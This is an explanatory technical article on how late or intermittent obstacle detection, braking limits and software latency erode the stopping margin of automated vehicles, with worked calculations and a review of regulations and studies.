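# Braking-distance safety margins in automated vehicles when distant obstacles are detected late or intermittently

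## The braking-distance calculation and what it assumes

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck that drives itself for at least part of a journey, using sensors to detect the road and traffic and a computer to steer, accelerate and brake. It must be able to stop for an obstacle in its lane, such as a broken-down car, a lost load or a person on foot. Its stopping distance includes the distance it travels at full speed while the sensors, computer and brakes respond. If the vehicle detects the obstacle from farther away than its stopping distance, it stops in time, and the difference is its safety margin. Otherwise, it hits the obstacle unless it can steer around it.

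At city speeds in good weather, the margin is usually comfortable. On a motorway, a car may need more than 100 m for braking alone, so its sensors have to detect a stationary object from further away than that. Late or intermittent detection reduces whatever margin remains.

Most automated vehicles use some mix of cameras, radar and lidar. A camera records an image, from which software identifies objects and, less directly, estimates their distance. Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance and speed from the echoes. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a detailed three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Different conditions impair each sensor. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, identifies water droplets in heavy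 rain as a problem for lidar, and sun glare and fog as problems for cameras.

How much safety relies on the sensors depends on who is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale, from level 0 to level 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and only levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems, which perform the complete driving task. According to a chart from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the person at level 2 is still driving and monitoring the road, even though the car steers and controls its own speed. At level 3, the system drives and the person must take over on request.

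Whether a driver is supervising matters for the calculation because an attentive person may notice a broken-down car long before the sensors report it. Drivers who use assistance systems must supervise them constantly, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. An automated driving system has no such backup, so it must detect obstacles from far enough away to stop in time. Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, can be present at any level of automation.

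### Stopping distance, impact speed and safe speed

Call the vehicle's speed v. The total delay, τ, is the time from the moment the obstacle becomes detectable until the brakes reach their working deceleration, a. During the delay the vehicle covers a distance of vτ. It then slows steadily from v to zero, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2a). The sum is the stopping distance:

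S = vτ + v²/(2a)

At twice the speed the delay term doubles and the braking term quadruples.

A car travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) first detects a stationary car 130 m ahead. If it brakes at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, which is firm but not the limit on a dry road, its braking distance is 111.1 m. With a total delay of 0.5 s, it travels another 16.7 m before the brakes take effect, so it needs 127.8 m and stops 2.2 m from the stationary car.

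Those 2.2 m are the whole safety margin, and at this speed every extra 0.1 s of delay uses up 3.3 m. The delay budget is the longest total delay that still lets the car stop before the obstacle. It equals the detection distance minus the braking distance, divided by the speed, which here is 18.9 m divided by 33.3 m/s, or 0.57 s.

A car that exceeds its budget still loses some speed before the collision. After braking over a distance d, it is travelling at √(v² − 2ad). With a delay of 1.5 s the car uses 50 m before it begins to brake, which leaves 80 m, and it hits the stationary car at 17.6 m/s, about 63 km/h. Other delays give these results:

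| Total delay | Stopping distance | Safety margin | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 127.8 m | 2.2 m | none |
| 0.6 s | 131.1 m | −1.1 m | 12 km/h |
| 0.7 s | 134.4 m | −4.4 m | 24 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 144.4 m | −14.4 m | 43 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 161.1 m | −31.1 m | 63 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 194.4 m | −64.4 m | 91 km/h |

When a car can't stop in time, its impact speed is √(2a × shortfall), where a is its braking deceleration and the shortfall is the extra distance it needed to stop. Because a square root rises most steeply near zero, impact speed increases fastest when the shortfall is small. A shortfall of about one metre already means a collision at 12 km/h.

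The formula also works in the other direction. Setting S equal to the detection distance D and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the vehicle can still stop:

v = a(−τ + √(τ² + 2D/a))

With a detection distance of 130 m and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is 121 km/h if the delay before braking is 0.5 s and 106 km/h if it is 1.5 s. A car with the longer delay that would hit the obstacle at 63 km/h when travelling at 120 km/h could therefore avoid the crash by driving 14 km/h slower. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, doubling the detection distance to 260 m raises the safe speed by only 44 percent, to 175 km/h, with the 0.5 s delay.

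### Stopping sight distance

Highway engineers used this calculation long before cars carried lidar. They call the result stopping sight distance, the length of road a driver must be able to see ahead to stop for something in the lane. Koppa, Fambro and Fitzpatrick (2000), in *New Stopping Sight Distance Model for Use in Highway Geometric Design*, date the formal model to 1940. Every road should offer this distance along its entire length, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Engineering and Technical Concepts*. American designers take their values from the "Green Book" of AASHTO, the state highway officials' association, which gives a driver reaction time of 2.5 s and a deceleration of 11.2 ft/s² (3.4 m/s²).

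Both values are deliberately cautious. The reaction time covers seeing the hazard, recognising it, deciding what to do and moving a foot to the brake. It is based partly on an experiment, described in *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety*, in which Johansson and Rumar timed 321 drivers who expected to brake. The mean was 0.66 s, but about one driver in ten took 1.5 s or longer. Drivers who did not expect to brake needed roughly another second, which brings the 1.5 s to 2.5 s. FHWA notes that most vehicles can exceed the assumed deceleration on wet pavement, even with bald tyres.

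At 75 mph (121 km/h), the Green Book values give a stopping distance of 820 ft (250 m), nearly twice the example car's 127.8 m. A little over half of the difference comes from the longer reaction time. By the same values, 130 m of clear view is enough for only 50 mph (80 km/h). The example car can stop within that distance from 120 km/h because it reacts five times as fast as the design driver and brakes harder. Its calculation leaves out the margin that road designers included for slow-reacting drivers and wet roads, and a car that relies on 130 m of detection uses only about half of the view that a road built for its speed should provide.

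An average human driver would not stop in time either. FHWA assumes that such a driver reacts in 1.1 s and brakes at about 5.4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 465 ft (142 m) from 75 mph. That is about 12 m more than the 130 m available to the example car, but a human driver can see further than 130 m on most motorways.

The 2.5 s reaction time may soon change. Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance* that the current values rest on data from the late 1990s. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, report newer figures from a study that recorded more than 3,400 drivers in everyday traffic. In the study's crashes and near-crashes, the mean reaction time was 1.3 s and the 90th percentile was 2.2 s. They recommend designing for 2.2 s and, on faster roads,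 a deceleration of 11.8 ft/s² (3.6 m/s²), which together would cut the stopping sight distance at 75 mph from 820 ft to 760 ft (232 m). They also calculate that about 3 percent of drivers would need more than the present 820 ft.

Crash data from Savolainen and colleagues suggest that the distance matters in practice. They found 0.43 crashes per million vehicle miles on freeway segments where the shortest view was 495 ft or less, and between 0.21 and 0.29 where it was 645 ft or more. Above 645 ft, the rate did not fall steadily as the view got longer. These are raw rates, and the bends and crests that shorten a driver's view can also cause crashes in other ways.

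The road standard does not apply directly to sensors, because it assumes a driver's eye 3.5 ft (1.07 m) above the road and an object 2 ft (0.61 m) high, roughly the height of a car's tail lights. A tyre lying just beyond a crest is lower than that, so it comes into view later for a human or a machine. A radar behind the front bumper sits lower than the driver's eye, so the crest hides the same object from it for longer, while a lidar on the roof has a line of sight to it sooner.

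### The duty to stop within the distance in view

Traffic law applies the same comparison to the driver. Under the United Nations' 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, drivers must be able to stop "within his range of forward vision" and short of any foreseeable obstruction. The British equivalent, Rule 126 in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, is to drive at a speed that lets you stop "well within the distance you can see to be clear". The German rule, in Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2022), a regional authority's copy of the federal traffic code, adds a cap of 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 m. Keeping to the cap is not enough to satisfy the rule, because by the road designers' values a driver at 50 km/h needs 63 m to stop.

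In the United States this duty is called assured clear distance ahead, a phrase that appears in the *Speed limits* section of the Ohio Revised Code. In Ohio, a charge under this rule need not specify how fast the accused was driving. That fits an offence that depends on speed relative to how far the driver can see, so 60 km/h can be lawful on a clear afternoon and unlawful in fog on the same road.

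For an automated vehicle, the natural reading is that the duty depends on how far the vehicle can reliably detect an obstacle, instead of how far a driver can see. The vehicle then has to stay within the speed given by the safe-speed formula, with D as that detection distance, and slow down when rain shortens it.

A two-second gap gives weaker protection than a full stopping distance. The Highway Code recommends at least that gap behind another vehicle on fast roads, and at 120 km/h it is 67 m, about half of the example car's stopping distance. The gap works because the vehicle in front also needs some distance to stop. It does little for a driver when that vehicle swerves away and reveals a stationary car.

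### The assumptions in the formula

The formula makes five simplifying assumptions, and the sections that follow test each of them.

The calculation assumes that the vehicle decelerates at a constant rate throughout braking. How hard it can brake depends heavily on the road. Vassilev and colleagues, who use the same two-part sum to judge how well software detects stop signs, calculate that a vehicle travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) with a reaction time of 1 s needs 25.8 m to stop on dry asphalt and 50.7 m on wet asphalt. The sensors are the same in both cases, but the wet case assumes a slippery road, with a friction coefficient of 0.25 against 0.75 for the dry road. If the car in the running example could brake at only 2.5 m/s², its braking distance alone would be 222 m.

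The formula also uses a single number for the total delay, although in traffic the delay varies from one encounter to the next, and an average hides that variation. A system that usually takes 0.5 s has a positive margin, but when it occasionally takes 0.8 s, it hits the stationary car at 32 km/h. The formula is too pessimistic in one small respect, because it assumes the vehicle stays at full speed until the whole delay is over, whereas real brakes begin to slow it while their pressure is still building.

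The formula also treats the detection distance as a sharp cutoff, with nothing detected at 131 m and everything detected at 129 m. In practice, detection depends on the object, the light and the weather, and it gets gradually worse with distance. When Vassilev and colleagues ran a set of image-recognition models on simulated and real driving scenes, fog and a low sun reduced performance the most, and performance fell as the object got further away. Their test therefore plots the models' average confidence that a stop sign is present against the distance to the sign. The vehicle passes if that confidence is above a set threshold while the sign is still further away than the stopping distance. The threshold has to be chosen, and they say that theirs suits one scenario and is not a universal benchmark.

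The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays detected once the sensors have found it. In real systems, detections flicker, meaning that an obstacle in plain view is detected in some sensor frames and missed in others. If the software waits for several detections before braking, to avoid false alarms, each missed frame delays braking further. In the example, the vehicle travels another 3.3 m for every tenth of a second of delay.

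Finally, the formula assumes that the vehicle only brakes. At high speed, steering can need much less room. In an idealised swerve, a car that moves 2 m sideways, accelerating and then decelerating laterally at 4 m/s², takes 1.4 s. At 120 km/h it travels 47 m in that time, against 111 m to brake to a standstill, so a vehicle with a negative safety margin may still avoid a crash by steering. But swerving requires an empty lane or shoulder and sensors that can confirm it is empty. A tyre that is already braking hard also has little grip left for turning.

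## How hard a vehicle can brake

The car in the running example brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 111 m to stop from 120 km/h. At 7 m/s², with the same sensors and software, it would need 79 m. The tyres, road and brakes determine how hard a vehicle can brake, and its engineers decide how much of that braking the software may use.

### What the tyres and the road allow

A vehicle slows because its tyres push against the road, and friction limits that push. The largest possible braking force is the vehicle's weight multiplied by the friction coefficient μ, a number that expresses how well the tyres grip the surface. Dividing by the mass gives the highest possible deceleration on a level road:

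a = μg

On a level road, tire friction limits a vehicle's deceleration to the friction coefficient times the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². Vassilev and colleagues give a coefficient of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, with the lowest values typical of ice. The limit is therefore about 7 to 8 m/s² on a dry road and 1 to 6 m/s² on a wet or icy one. From 120 km/h, the braking distance is 71 to 81 m on the dry road and 94 to 566 m on the wet or icy one.

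Mori, Storms and Peters (2023) are more optimistic about wet roads. In *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, they work out which surrounding vehicles a motorway car has to detect. They set the friction limit at 10 m/s² and assume that an emergency stop reaches at least 7 m/s² even on a wet surface. The wet-road figure may be fair for good tyres on a damp motorway, but they warn that their values do not suit every situation. They also note that reliable information about local friction is hard to obtain, so a vehicle usually has to assume a value.

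Gravity adds to the braking force on a climb and works against it on a descent. A 5 percent downhill slope reduces deceleration by 0.49 m/s². If the example car applied the same brake force there as on a level road, its braking distance would grow from 111 m to 123 m and its delay budget would fall from 0.57 s to 0.20 s. The software can compensate by braking harder, as long as the tyres have enough grip.

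Cornering also uses grip, which leaves less for braking. Mori and colleagues use Kamm's circle, a simple model in which a tyre has one total acceleration to share between braking and cornering. The braking available is √(a² − c²), where a is the friction limit and c the sideways acceleration. A car at 120 km/h in a flat bend of 700 m radius needs 1.6 m/s² for cornering. With a friction coefficient of 0.75, it can still brake at 7.2 m/s² out of a possible 7.4. With a coefficient of 0.25, the bend reduces its maximum braking by about a quarter, from 2.5 to 1.9 m/s².

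Load cancels out of the friction formula because a heavier vehicle also presses its tyres harder onto the road. But the braking force needed grows with mass, so a fully loaded vehicle may reach the limit of its brakes before the limit of its tyres. Worn tyres grip much less well in the wet because shallow tread can't clear the water, and brakes weaken when they get hot.

### What the brake rules require

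Vehicle regulations set a floor under braking performance. For cars, the main international rule is UN Regulation 13-H, which EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, publishes in full. From 100 km/h with cold brakes, a car must average at least 6.43 m/s² once the brakes have taken full effect. It must also stop within this distance, with v in km/h and s in metres:

s = 0.1v + 0.0060v²

The stopping-distance limit of 0.1v + 0.006v² metres, with v in km/h, comes to 70 m at 100 km/h. The first term allows 0.36 s of travel at full speed while the brakes take hold. The second is the braking distance v²/(2a) at a deceleration of 6.43 m/s², converted to km/h. The US rule for cars, Standard No. 135 in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), has the same 70 m limit.

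Heavy vehicles have lower requirements. The UN minimum for buses and heavier trucks is 5 m/s², according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping uses the same figure for them. In the United States, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2009) limited the stopping distance from 60 mph (97 km/h) to 250 ft (76 m) for about 99 percent of heavy truck tractors, loaded to their maximum weight. The previous limit was 355 ft (108 m), according to a later NHTSA notice. An agency summary titled *Brakes* gives a limit of 310 ft (94 m) for the few very heavy tractors built for severe service.

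| Vehicle and test | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Car, UN, 100 km/h, cold brakes | 6.43 m/s², stop within 70 m |
| Car, UN, high-speed test at up to 160 km/h | 5.76 m/s² |
| Car, UN, hot brakes | 4.82 m/s² |
| Car, UN, after a failure in the main brakes | 2.44 m/s² |
| Car, US, 100 km/h, cold brakes | stop within 70 m |
| Bus or heavier truck, UN | 5 m/s² |
| Most loaded truck tractors, US, 60 mph | stop within 76 m (averages 4.7 m/s²) |
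| Loaded severe-service tractors, US, 60 mph | stop within 94 m (averages 3.8 m/s²) |

The average decelerations for the US tractors are calculated from the stopping distances. They include the time braking force takes to build up, so the deceleration at full braking is somewhat higher.

Under the US formula for cars, the stopping limit from 60 mph is 66 m, and the limit for most tractors is only about 16 percent longer. The gap on the road is probably wider, because many cars brake much better than the law requires. Trucks also drive more slowly. At 90 km/h, a truck that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 62.5 m to stop, which leaves a delay budget of 2.7 s if the detection distance is 130 m. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, it needs 127 m, and the budget falls to 0.1 s.

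These minimums come from tests in favourable conditions. The US test uses a surface with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, well above the 0.70 to 0.80 that Vassilev and colleagues give for dry asphalt, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. The driver makes six stops, each as short as possible, and the car passes if one of them is within the limit. Both the UN and US tests cover the car fully loaded and nearly empty.

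The hot-brake test comes closer to a long mountain descent. The driver of a loaded car brakes 15 times at 3 m/s², starting a new cycle every 45 s, and the car must then reach 75 percent of the required cold performance. At that minimum of 4.82 m/s², the example car would have a delay budget of 0.44 s. If a brake failure left it with 2.44 m/s², it would hit the stationary car at 79 km/h even if it began braking the instant it detected that car.

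### Brake build-up

Brakes need time to reach full force. Suppose that deceleration rises in a straight line from zero to a over a time t. During the rise, the vehicle loses at/2 of its speed and travels vt − at²/6. It then brakes at the full rate from the lower speed v − at/2, which takes a further (v − at/2)²/(2a). Multiplied out, this second distance is v²/(2a) − vt/2 + at²/8. The sum of the two is:

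S = v²/(2a) + vt/2 − at²/24

If the brakes take time t to build up to full force, a vehicle travelling at speed v needs about vt/2 more distance to stop, as if it had kept its initial speed for half of that time and then braked at the full rate. UN Regulation 13-H allows power-assisted brakes up to 0.6 s to reach the prescribed performance in an emergency. At 120 km/h and a full braking rate of 5 m/s², a 0.6 s build-up adds about 10 m, an approximation that is less than 8 cm too high.

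The total delay runs until the brakes reach the assumed deceleration, so it includes the whole build-up, although only half of that time adds to the stopping distance. With a build-up of 0.6 s, the example car can have a total delay of 0.87 s, which is 0.3 s over its delay budget of 0.57 s, and still stop in time. That leaves 0.27 s for the sensors and the software. Trucks have less time to spare because their brakes use compressed air, which usually takes longer to build up force than the hydraulic fluid in a car's brakes.

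### The delay budget at different decelerations

The example car's delay budget depends heavily on how hard it can brake:

| Deceleration | Friction coefficient needed | Braking distance | Delay budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | 0.92 | 61.7 m | 2.05 s |
| 8 m/s² | 0.82 | 69.4 m | 1.82 s |
| 7 m/s² | 0.71 | 79.4 m | 1.52 s |
| 5 m/s² | 0.51 | 111.1 m | 0.57 s |
| 4 m/s² | 0.41 | 138.9 m | none |

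Reducing deceleration from 9 to 8 m/s² shortens the time available to react by about a quarter of a second, but reducing it from 5 to 4 m/s² leaves no time to react. The car needs at least 4.3 m/s² to stop within 130 m even if it reacts instantly. At 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at 30 km/h even with no delay.

A designer who assumes 5 m/s² is being cautious on a dry road, where the car can probably brake at 7 m/s² and tolerate almost a second more delay than calculated. A dry-road test can therefore miss a system that is too slow. A car with a total delay of 1.2 s, more than twice its budget, stops with 10.6 m to spare on a dry test track when braking at 7 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the same car hits the obstacle at 52 km/h.

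On a still more slippery surface, 5 m/s² is no longer a cautious assumption for deceleration. To stop within 130 m after a delay of 0.5 s, the car could travel at no more than 87 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and 56 km/h with a coefficient of 0.1. Rain can lengthen the braking distance and also tends to shorten the detection distance.

### Limits that engineers choose

The reserve on a dry road exists only if the software will brake harder than the assumed figure. Braking that hard is usually undesirable, because passengers dislike it and drivers seldom do it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of drivers stopping for a yellow light, with a median deceleration of 3.0 m/s² and an 85th percentile of 3.9 m/s². The paper also analyses recorded traffic in which one vehicle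 cut in front of another. About one driver in ten braked harder than 2 m/s² in response, and about one in a hundred braked harder than 4.4 m/s². At the yellow-light median of 3.0 m/s², the example car would need 185 m to stop, so it can't avoid the stationary car with braking that most passengers would regard as normal.

Hard braking also endangers the vehicle behind. Mori and colleagues adopt a requirement from German traffic law that a vehicle must not restrict the one following it by braking unnecessarily. Suppose a driver follows the example car at 120 km/h, reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 5 m/s², the follower needs a gap of about 20 m to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 9 m/s², the follower needs about 68 m, slightly more than a two-second gap. A stationary car in the lane still justifies hard braking, so a braking limit suited to everyday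 driving can be wrong in an emergency.

Engineers can also cap deceleration in the software, for example to reduce the harm from braking for something that isn't there. Such a limit was a factor in the 2018 fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Even without an explicit cap, planning software may respond in time but brake far too gently, which is harder to notice.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for level 4 driving, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They gave the program the true positions of all other road users, so late or intermittent detection could not affect the results. They ran 783 cases three times each, covering 14 kinds of encounter. For most encounters, they graded each case by the gentlest manoeuvre that would avoid a collision and left out cases where no vehicle could avoid one. They set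 the physical limit on braking at 7.06 m/s², for a dry road.

The program avoided every collision in only six of the 14 kinds of encounter. In one of the others, it was driving around a roundabout at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) when another vehicle merged into its path, and 102 of 222 runs ended in a collision. The program had begun to brake within 1.5 s in 82 of those 102 runs, so a test that measured only reaction time would have passed most of them. But in 96 of the 102, its average deceleration was 0.5 m/s² or less. From 4.5 m/s, a vehicle needs 2 m to stop at 5 m/s² and 20 m at 0.5 m/s².

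Liu and colleagues treated the program as a black box, so the cause of the weak braking is unclear. The simulated vehicle could brake harder. In all 36 collisions where the program turned right into the path of crossing traffic, deceleration peaked at 4.2 to 4.7 m/s² in the last 1.4 s before impact. The median in the first half of the manoeuvre was only 0.47 m/s², but the late hard braking raised the average over the whole manoeuvre enough to make it look adequate.

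Two of the roundabout cases failed in the opposite way. The program reached the merging point first and braked almost to a standstill just beyond it, and the other vehicle hit it from behind. In the cut-in test, the program had no collisions, but it did not match its braking to the danger. It started braking within 0.1 s, and its average deceleration was between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in every run, although the deceleration needed ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 m/s².

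When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a marked crossing, the program hit them in 78 of 99 runs. In the runs where it braked, it started 1.0 to 3.1 s after the pedestrian stepped out, and in three-quarters of those runs it braked too gently to leave even a small clearance. At a marked crossing, it started braking within 1.5 s and hit nobody in 150 runs.

Autoware.Universe is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues say that it may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. The test speeds were also low, so the collision rates are a poor guide to robotaxis or motorway driving. The roundabout runs still show that good detection and a quick reaction are not enough to prevent collisions. In the stopping-distance formula, a is the deceleration the vehicle applies, which may be far below what its tyres could deliver.

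### Steering instead of braking

The 2 m swerve described earlier takes the example car 47 m, against 111 m for braking. More generally, moving sideways by a distance w, with a sideways acceleration and then deceleration of c, takes 2√(w/c) seconds. The time does not depend on the car's speed, so the distance covered grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with its square. The two distances are equal at:

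v = 4a√(w/c)

Above 51 km/h, a 2 m swerve at 4 m/s² needs less room than braking at 5 m/s². Steering has a larger advantage on slippery roads, because halving the grip doubles the braking distance but makes the swerve only about 40 percent longer. With a friction coefficient of 0.25, the example car at 120 km/h needs 227 m to brake and 60 m to swerve, if it uses all its grip.

Wischnewski, Geisslinger and colleagues (2022), in *Indy Autonomous Challenge*, simulated an autonomous race car approaching a stationary car on the main straight of the Indianapolis oval. They ran their complete prediction, planning and control software but gave it the exact position of the obstacle. At each speed, they measured how far away the car had to detect the obstacle to steer around it. This distance levelled off at about 100 m above 200 km/h, partly because the planning software did not begin to swerve any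 earlier. They also calculated that ideal braking at 14 m/s², far harder than a road car can brake, would take 110 m from 200 km/h and 248 m from 300 km/h.

Their 100 m excludes the time needed to detect the obstacle. At 300 km/h, 200 ms of processing adds 17 m, and the team aimed to detect obstacles at 130 to 150 m. A longer delay adds the same distance whether the car swerves or brakes.

Road cars usually steer more gently than race cars. Mori and colleagues note that drivers at motorway speeds normally use sideways accelerations of only 1 to 2 m/s². At that rate, moving over one 3.5 m lane at 120 km/h takes 88 to 125 m, about the same distance as braking to a stop at 5 m/s². Steering therefore has an advantage only if the car swerves sharply, which its software must allow. When Liu and colleagues sent an oncoming vehicle into Autoware.Universe's lane, the program did not steer away in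 any of 153 runs, and 109 ended in a collision.

A swerve also needs a free lane to end in. The simulated race car had open track beside the obstacle. On a motorway, a swerve could hit a vehicle alongside, and a vehicle approaching quickly from behind may have no time to slow down. The automated vehicle must know that the next lane is clear, beside it and some way behind, before it gets too close to the obstacle to stop by braking. The example car can delay a sharp 2 m swerve until it is 47 m from the stationary car. If it waits that long and then finds the next lane occupied, it will hit the stationary car at 91 km/h if it brakes at 5 m/s², or at 58 km/h if it brakes at 9 m/s². Unless it already knows that the lane is free, it has to start braking at least 111 m away, as if it could not swerve.

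## The delay between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes acting

If the example car brakes at 5 m/s², its delay budget is 0.57 s. In that time a sensor must record the stationary car, software must detect it and decide to brake, and the brakes must build up force. Most of the detailed timings come from university researchers who instrumented open-source driving software.

### From the sensor to the brakes

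The delay starts with the wait for the sensor's next measurement. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 ms between them, and a lidar that turns ten times a second sweeps past each point every 100 ms. With the lidar, the wait is almost 100 ms if a stationary car comes into range just after the beam has passed, close to zero if it comes into range just before, and 50 ms on average.

The sensor then has to finish its frame. A camera has to complete its exposure, which takes longer at night. Software that processes lidar data one full turn at a time has to wait for the turn to end. If each turn starts and ends behind the vehicle, the data on the road ahead is already 50 ms old by then.

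Next, the data passes through a series of programs. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed this part of the chain on a full-size level 4 vehicle with seven cameras and a lidar turning ten times a second. The vehicle ran Autoware.Universe, the program that did badly in the Mcity simulations. The researchers started the clock when the sensor data entered the software and stopped it when the planning software reached a decision. The average over ten-minute runs was 522 ms, in four stages:

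- Preprocessing, which prepares the raw sensor data, took 91 ms.
- Localisation, which works out where the vehicle is on its map, took 31 ms.
- Perception, which detects and tracks objects, took 281 ms.
- Planning, which chooses a path and speed, took 119 ms.

Computing took 152 ms of the 522 ms. The other 369 ms was spent passing messages between programs through the middleware, the software layer that connects them. The middleware converts each message into a stream of bytes, copies it and converts it back, and a single lidar frame holds 115,200 points. In the planning stage, messages took 112 of the 119 ms. Doubling the speed of message passing on this vehicle would have saved 185 ms, compared with 76 ms for doubling the speed of all the computing.

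To avoid the conversion, He and Shi had the sensor programs write data into memory that the other programs can read directly. New frames overwrite old ones, so a program that falls behind skips to the latest data instead of working through a queue. They used this for localisation, which then produced 9.5 results a second instead of 7.5. From the measured message times, they estimate that using it throughout would cut the average delay from 522 to 290 ms. A car at 120 km/h travels 7.7 m in the time saved.

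The neural network also accounts for little of the delay in a much smaller vehicle. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a model car that steers by neural network around a printed track of about 3 by 3 m. The median time from taking a picture to adjusting the motors was 59.5 ms, of which the neural network took 2.5 ms.

Messages don't always account for most of the delay. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023), a study of slow runs in level 4 software, found that messages took negligible time in Apollo, the open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo ran on a desktop-class computer connected to a driving simulator, and took 74 ms on average and 203 ms at worst to get from lidar data to a control command. The software, computers and test conditions all differ from He and Shi's, so Apollo wouldn't necessarily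 be seven times faster on the same vehicle.

Programs can also delay each other. Liu, Wang and Zhao divide reaction time into the wait for the sensor, the computing time and "bubbles", periods when new data waits because a program is still busy or runs on a fixed timer. Apollo's fusion program, which combines results from different sensors, runs ten times a second to match the lidar. An object that only a camera has detected can therefore wait up to another 100 ms, even though the camera takes 20 to 30 pictures a second. The fusion program also ignores a new object until it has appeared in several frames, to avoid reacting to false detections.

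Once the planning software decides to brake, it sends a command to the brake controller, and the brakes build up force. UN rules allow power-assisted brakes up to 0.6 s to do this in an emergency, which adds about as much stopping distance as travelling at the initial speed for half that time.

### The chain in metres

The table applies He and Shi's timings to the running example, assuming a lidar that turns ten times a second and the slowest brake build-up the UN rules allow. The average case uses their mean for each stage. The slow case uses the 99th percentile (the time only one run in a hundred exceeds) and the longest wait for the lidar.

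| Step | Average case | Distance at 120 km/h | Slow case | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the lidar beam | 50 ms | 1.7 m | 100 ms | 3.3 m |
| Rest of the lidar turn | 50 ms | 1.7 m | 50 ms | 1.7 m |
| Preprocessing | 91 ms | 3.0 m | 158 ms | 5.3 m |
| Localisation | 31 ms | 1.0 m | 91 ms | 3.0 m |
| Perception | 281 ms | 9.4 m | 521 ms | 17.4 m |
| Planning | 119 ms | 4.0 m | 267 ms | 8.9 m |
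| Brake build-up | 600 ms | 9.9 m | 600 ms | 9.9 m |
| Total | 1,222 ms | 30.7 m | 1,787 ms | 49.5 m |

The example car needs 111.1 m of its 130 m for braking, which leaves 18.9 m for the entire delay. In the average case it hits the stationary car at 39 km/h, and in the slow case at 63 km/h. The table leaves out the time the command takes to reach the brake controller and any wait for several frames, so the actual delay could be longer.

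Some of the delay is easy to reduce. If braking built up in 0.2 s, the average-case impact would be at 26 km/h. If the car also had He and Shi's faster messages, it would stop 2.6 m short of the obstacle. Harder braking helps more than either change. At 7 m/s², the car has 50.6 m to spare, which covers even the slow case with about 1 m left.

### Why the average misleads

If Apollo's average of 74 ms replaces the delays of the four software stages, the example car stops 3.2 m before the stationary car. If the obstacle instead appears at the worst moment of the lidar's rotation and Apollo takes its longest time, 203 ms, the example car hits the stationary car at 19 km/h.

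A system that processes ten frames a second exceeds its 99th-percentile processing time once every ten seconds on average. Most of these slow frames do no harm because nothing is in the way. When an obstacle appears at the limit of the budget, the chance that it coincides with a slow frame is one in a hundred, or higher if slow frames cluster in difficult traffic.

Long processing delays do seem to cluster in scenes with heavy traffic or unclear objects, where a slow response is most dangerous. Neural networks take roughly the same time for every image, because they perform the same operations whatever the image shows. The programs around them often process objects one at a time, so they take longer when there are more objects. In Liu, Wang and Zhao's tests, heavy traffic multiplied Apollo's prediction time by 1.5 and its planning time by 1.8. Apollo also runs an additional check when its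 neural network has low confidence about an object, which adds up to 28 ms.

Processing can also slow down for reasons unrelated to the scene. Two programs may need the graphics processor at once, so one has to wait, or they may compete for the same fast memory. In Apollo, copying data to the graphics processor took 0.5 ms on average but 19 ms in the worst case. The order in which a computer runs its tasks also affects the delay. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) compared several schedulers on a simulated version of Autoware running on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. One gave a clearly shorter worst-case time from the lidar to the collision check than the others, with no change to the driving software.

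Liu, Wang and Zhao cite a report on commercial automated vehicles that gives an average delay of 164 ms and a slow case of 740 ms. At 5.6 m/s (20 km/h), the vehicle can avoid an obstacle 5 m away with the average delay, but needs 8.3 m with the 740 ms delay. At 120 km/h, the same difference in delay adds 19.2 m to the stopping distance, slightly more than the example car's entire margin.

In He and Shi's results, the 99th percentile for the whole chain, 1,037 ms, is exactly the sum of the 99th percentiles of the four stages. That total is right only if all four stages are slow in the same run, so it probably overstates how often the chain takes that long. Busy traffic can slow several stages together, which makes the sum more realistic. The mean of 522 ms doesn't have this problem, because means can be added. The 99th percentile for perception (521 ms) is also higher than the listed maximum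 (515 ms), which is impossible, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

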